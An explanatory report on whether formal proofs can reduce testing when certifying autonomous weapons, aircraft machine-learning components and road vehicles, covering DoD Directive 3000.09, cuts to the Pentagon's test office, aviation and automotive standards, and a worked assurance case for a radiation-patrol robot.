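The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, as well as realistic developmental and operational testing. It doesn't specify a method of verification, so a proof can count towards the verification requirement, but the weapon must still go through the tests.

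Together, these activities must give enough confidence that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it. They must also show that it completes each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else ends the engagement or asks the operator for input. Engineers could prove part of this, for example that the software never gives a firing command when the calculated position is outside the permitted area. They would still need trials to find out whether jamming can make that position wrong.

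Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions include supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles by engaging incoming missiles and other equipment. A weapon needs new approvals if changes to its algorithms, missions or targets take it outside the earlier approval. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through this process, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight the reviewers give to proofs.

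Formal evidence could most clearly reduce testing under the rules for updates. After the first operational tests, developers must check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. Each new operating state needs its own tests. A change to the state transition matrix, which lists the permitted moves between states, may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. A model checker could show that an update leaves these moves unchanged. That result would give the test office a precise reason not to order new tests, though the office could still order them.

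### Changes to the test office and the directive

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which assesses new weapons independently of the services that buy them, makes this decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink in May 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from POGO, a group that monitors government, puts the loss at more than half the staff and says the office now oversees 99 fewer programmes.

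*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It also says several factors contributed to the shorter oversight list. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the test office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons.

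An understaffed office might welcome evidence that a computer can check, but someone still has to judge whether the specification suits the mission. That takes time and expertise that the office already lacks for some of its work.

The directive is also under revision. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and requires a review every year after that, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. One stated aim of the memorandum is to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing. He raised friendly fire, harm to civilians and enemy manipulation, but did not mention using proofs to make up for shorter tests.

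Some members of Congress want to put parts of the existing policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the headline of Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

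GAO has separately recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it plans a purchase and that it test in repeated rounds, using digital twins (detailed computer models of the weapon). The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. These reforms would move testing earlier, as the 2015 strategy proposed, but would not replace it with formal proof.

### Aviation rules for learned components

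DO-333 does not solve the problem of certifying neural networks in aircraft. A proof compares code with low-level requirements, but nobody writes requirements from which a programmer could derive a network's weights, because the weights come from training. Engineers can prove that the code does the network's arithmetic correctly, but this does not show that the weights give good answers.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed an approach called learning assurance to fill this gap. Developers must show that their data represent the operational design domain, that the network performs well on new data, and that its output remains stable when inputs change slightly or conditions are poor. EASA's guidance lists formal methods as one possible way to show stability and robustness. The March 2024 edition covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous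 systems for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), a report by EASA and the aerospace company Collins, examines where proofs might fit. Its example is a neural network that estimates a bearing's remaining life from measurements of its condition. Engineers can specify some of the network's behaviour without knowing the right answer for every input. For instance, a small error in one measurement should change the estimate only slightly, and signs of more wear should never increase the estimated life. Collins later supplied similar problems to the network verification competition, and the 2026 winner settled all of them. This is good evidence that formal methods can check useful properties of an aircraft network. But this network supports maintenance decisions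 and takes only a few hundred measurements as input, so it is a much easier case than a network that steers an aircraft using camera images.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324) since 2019 for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. The drafts cover only components that finish learning before they enter service, which avoids the need for a new proof after every update in flight.

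### Road vehicle standards and approval

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, has four levels of risk and recommends methods for each. For verifying a software unit, it rates testing against the requirements "highly recommended" at every level. It rates formal verification "recommended", the weaker of its two ratings, and only at the two highest levels. A developer who proves a braking function correct therefore still has a strong reason to test it.

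ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI components. It covers their safety requirements, data and testing. Developers who follow it combine the evidence in an assurance argument. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before experts have agreed on a full standard.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires an independently assessed safety case for the complete vehicle. It does not set a number of test miles or prescribe a particular technique. A developer could therefore use the earlier braking proof, but would also have to support its assumptions about grip and response time, and keep checking them once the vehicle is in operation.

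In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The federal government does not approve driving software before sale, so there is no federal approval test that a proof could replace. Some states, such as California, require permits. In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 requires authorities to examine the manufacturer's safety documentation and to test a fully automated vehicle on tracks and public roads. The regulation sets conditions for relying on simulation but has no equivalent of DO-333, the aviation supplement on formal methods.

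### A proof and a test in one assurance case

An assurance case starts with a claim about the system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw such a case, claims are called goals. A strategy explains how a goal divides into smaller ones, a context records the conditions or definitions that apply, and a solution points to the evidence. The Department of Defense guidebook also recommends recording defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false.

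*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents part of an assurance case for a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot slows down when radiation passes a lower limit and halts when it passes an upper one. A model checker compared the controller's commands with a specification in which a critical reading leads to the command "speed zero". This check only rules out wrong commands, so on its own it would accept a controller that froze after a critical reading and sent no command. A second check proved that the controller never gets stuck in any of its 209 states. Together, the two checks show that the controller's next action after a critical reading is to command the robot to stop.

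Suppose the operator needs to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that when radiation exceeds the upper limit, the robot fails to halt in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. The table adds test results to the study's proofs.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The controller commands a stop after every critical reading | Model checking | The specification omits a way of operating the robot |
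| The program on the robot behaves like the model | Comparison of recorded runs with the model | No recorded run included the situation that matters |
| The sensor misses fewer than 1% of critical levels | 368 trials with a radiation source and no misses | The sensor becomes less sensitive with age |
| The robot fails to halt after fewer than 1% of stop commands | 368 braking trials without a failure | The floor is wet or the brakes are worn |

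If the first two claims are true, the robot can fail only if the sensor misses the radiation or the brakes fail. The two limits of 1 per cent add up to the required 2 per cent. The team needs 368 trials for each limit instead of the usual 299 because it has to be 95 per cent confident that both limits hold.

The team could instead test the complete robot, which would take only 149 trials without a failure. However, those trials would have to start again each time the controller's software changed, while the 736 trials of the sensor and brakes would remain valid. The proof therefore starts to save tests at the fifth software version, when testing the complete robot each time would have taken 745 trials. The team should still run some trials of the complete robot, in case the argument has left out a cause of failure.

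The study also includes a formula that differs from the claim it supports. The claim is that critical radiation always triggers emergency mode, but the formula requires that the robot will certainly, at some point, be in emergency mode while radiation is critical. A patrol that never met critical radiation would violate this formula, while a robot that ignored the first critical reading and responded to the second could satisfy it. The separate check of the stop command covers much of the intended requirement, but someone who read only the English sentence in the assurance case would not notice the difference.

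Abeywickrama and colleagues also wrote a tool that reruns the probability calculations and regenerates the argument whenever an engineer changes a formal property. This keeps the case up to date and avoids copying errors. The tool does not yet do this for the checks of the stop command, whose results engineers link by hand. They also mark by hand the claims that need evidence from operation, such as the claim that radiation readings stay within the assumed range.

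### How rarely developers use these methods

For *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked developers how they checked autonomous functions. Simulation-based testing was the most common method at 20 per cent, followed by unit and integration testing at 19 per cent and manual reviews at 18 per cent. Automated model analysis, the category closest to formal verification, was the least common at 3 per cent.

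The survey appeared in 2025, but people answered it between April and June 2019, well before AI could write most proofs. Only 34 people answered this question, so 3 per cent would be one person. They could choose several methods, and if the percentages are shares of all their choices, the figure might represent two or three people. This is good evidence that few of these developers used such analysis, but far too little to estimate the industry's rate today. The researchers are repeating the survey.

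Only 12 per cent of the autonomous components used machine learning, and most used conventional methods such as fixed rules and planning programs, so the difficulty of verifying neural networks cannot explain most of this result. Requirements may have been a larger obstacle. A proof must start from a formal statement, but developers wrote requirements in ordinary language more than twice as often as in a formal notation.

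Skills, cost and tools are the usual explanations. The Pentagon guidebook cites the price of specialised expertise and tools. In an abstract for the CAV 2026 workshop *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)*, Darren Cofer of Collins writes that large technology companies now use formal methods at scale, but that defence and aerospace companies still face barriers.

Doubt about whether a proof will count in place of tests is a further reason. Only 24 per cent of the systems in the survey went through certification, so most of the developers had no certifier who could have accepted a proof instead of a test. A developer who does need approval may pay for a proof and still have to run all the usual tests.

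### Whether proofs would crowd out independent testing

One argument against giving proofs too much credit too soon is that the developer usually chooses the model, the specification and the assumptions. Managers of a late programme may also use a proof to justify cancelling trials in which outsiders would have seen the weapon fail. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 so that developers and the services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. POGO traces the decision to failures such as the Sergeant York air defence gun and the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in combat. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that Congress values the office as an honest broker.

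The main reply is that outsiders can recheck a proof by running the same files through the original checker or a different one, often for much less than repeating a weapon trial would cost. A developer can also choose which test runs to report, but cannot make a sound checker accept an invalid proof.

Rechecking guards well against the risk that developers might misreport their results, but less well against the risk that they chose the wrong thing to prove. An outsider who rechecked the formula about emergency mode would get the same answer as the developer, and would find the mismatch only by comparing the formula with the English claim. Rechecking also requires the specification, the model or code, and the tools, some of which a supplier may want to keep secret, whereas a test team can fly a drone without seeing any of its code.

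RATP avoided much of this problem on the Paris metro because its own engineers tested suppliers' software and, on later projects, also proved safety properties of it. A buyer with enough staff can therefore combine independent review with formal proof. After the cuts at DOT&E, the Pentagon may find this harder than RATP did.

The risk to independence also depends on which tests a proof replaces. DOT&E oversees operational tests, so it loses little when a developer replaces its own unit tests with unit proofs. It would lose much more if operational trials were routinely cancelled because of a proof that an update had changed nothing important. As a safeguard, the office could run a random sample of the cancelled tests anyway. If it ran 59 and all of them passed, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 20 of the cancelled tests would have failed. A failure would show that the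 proof did not cover everything the test did, and the office could then restore the other tests cancelled on the same argument.
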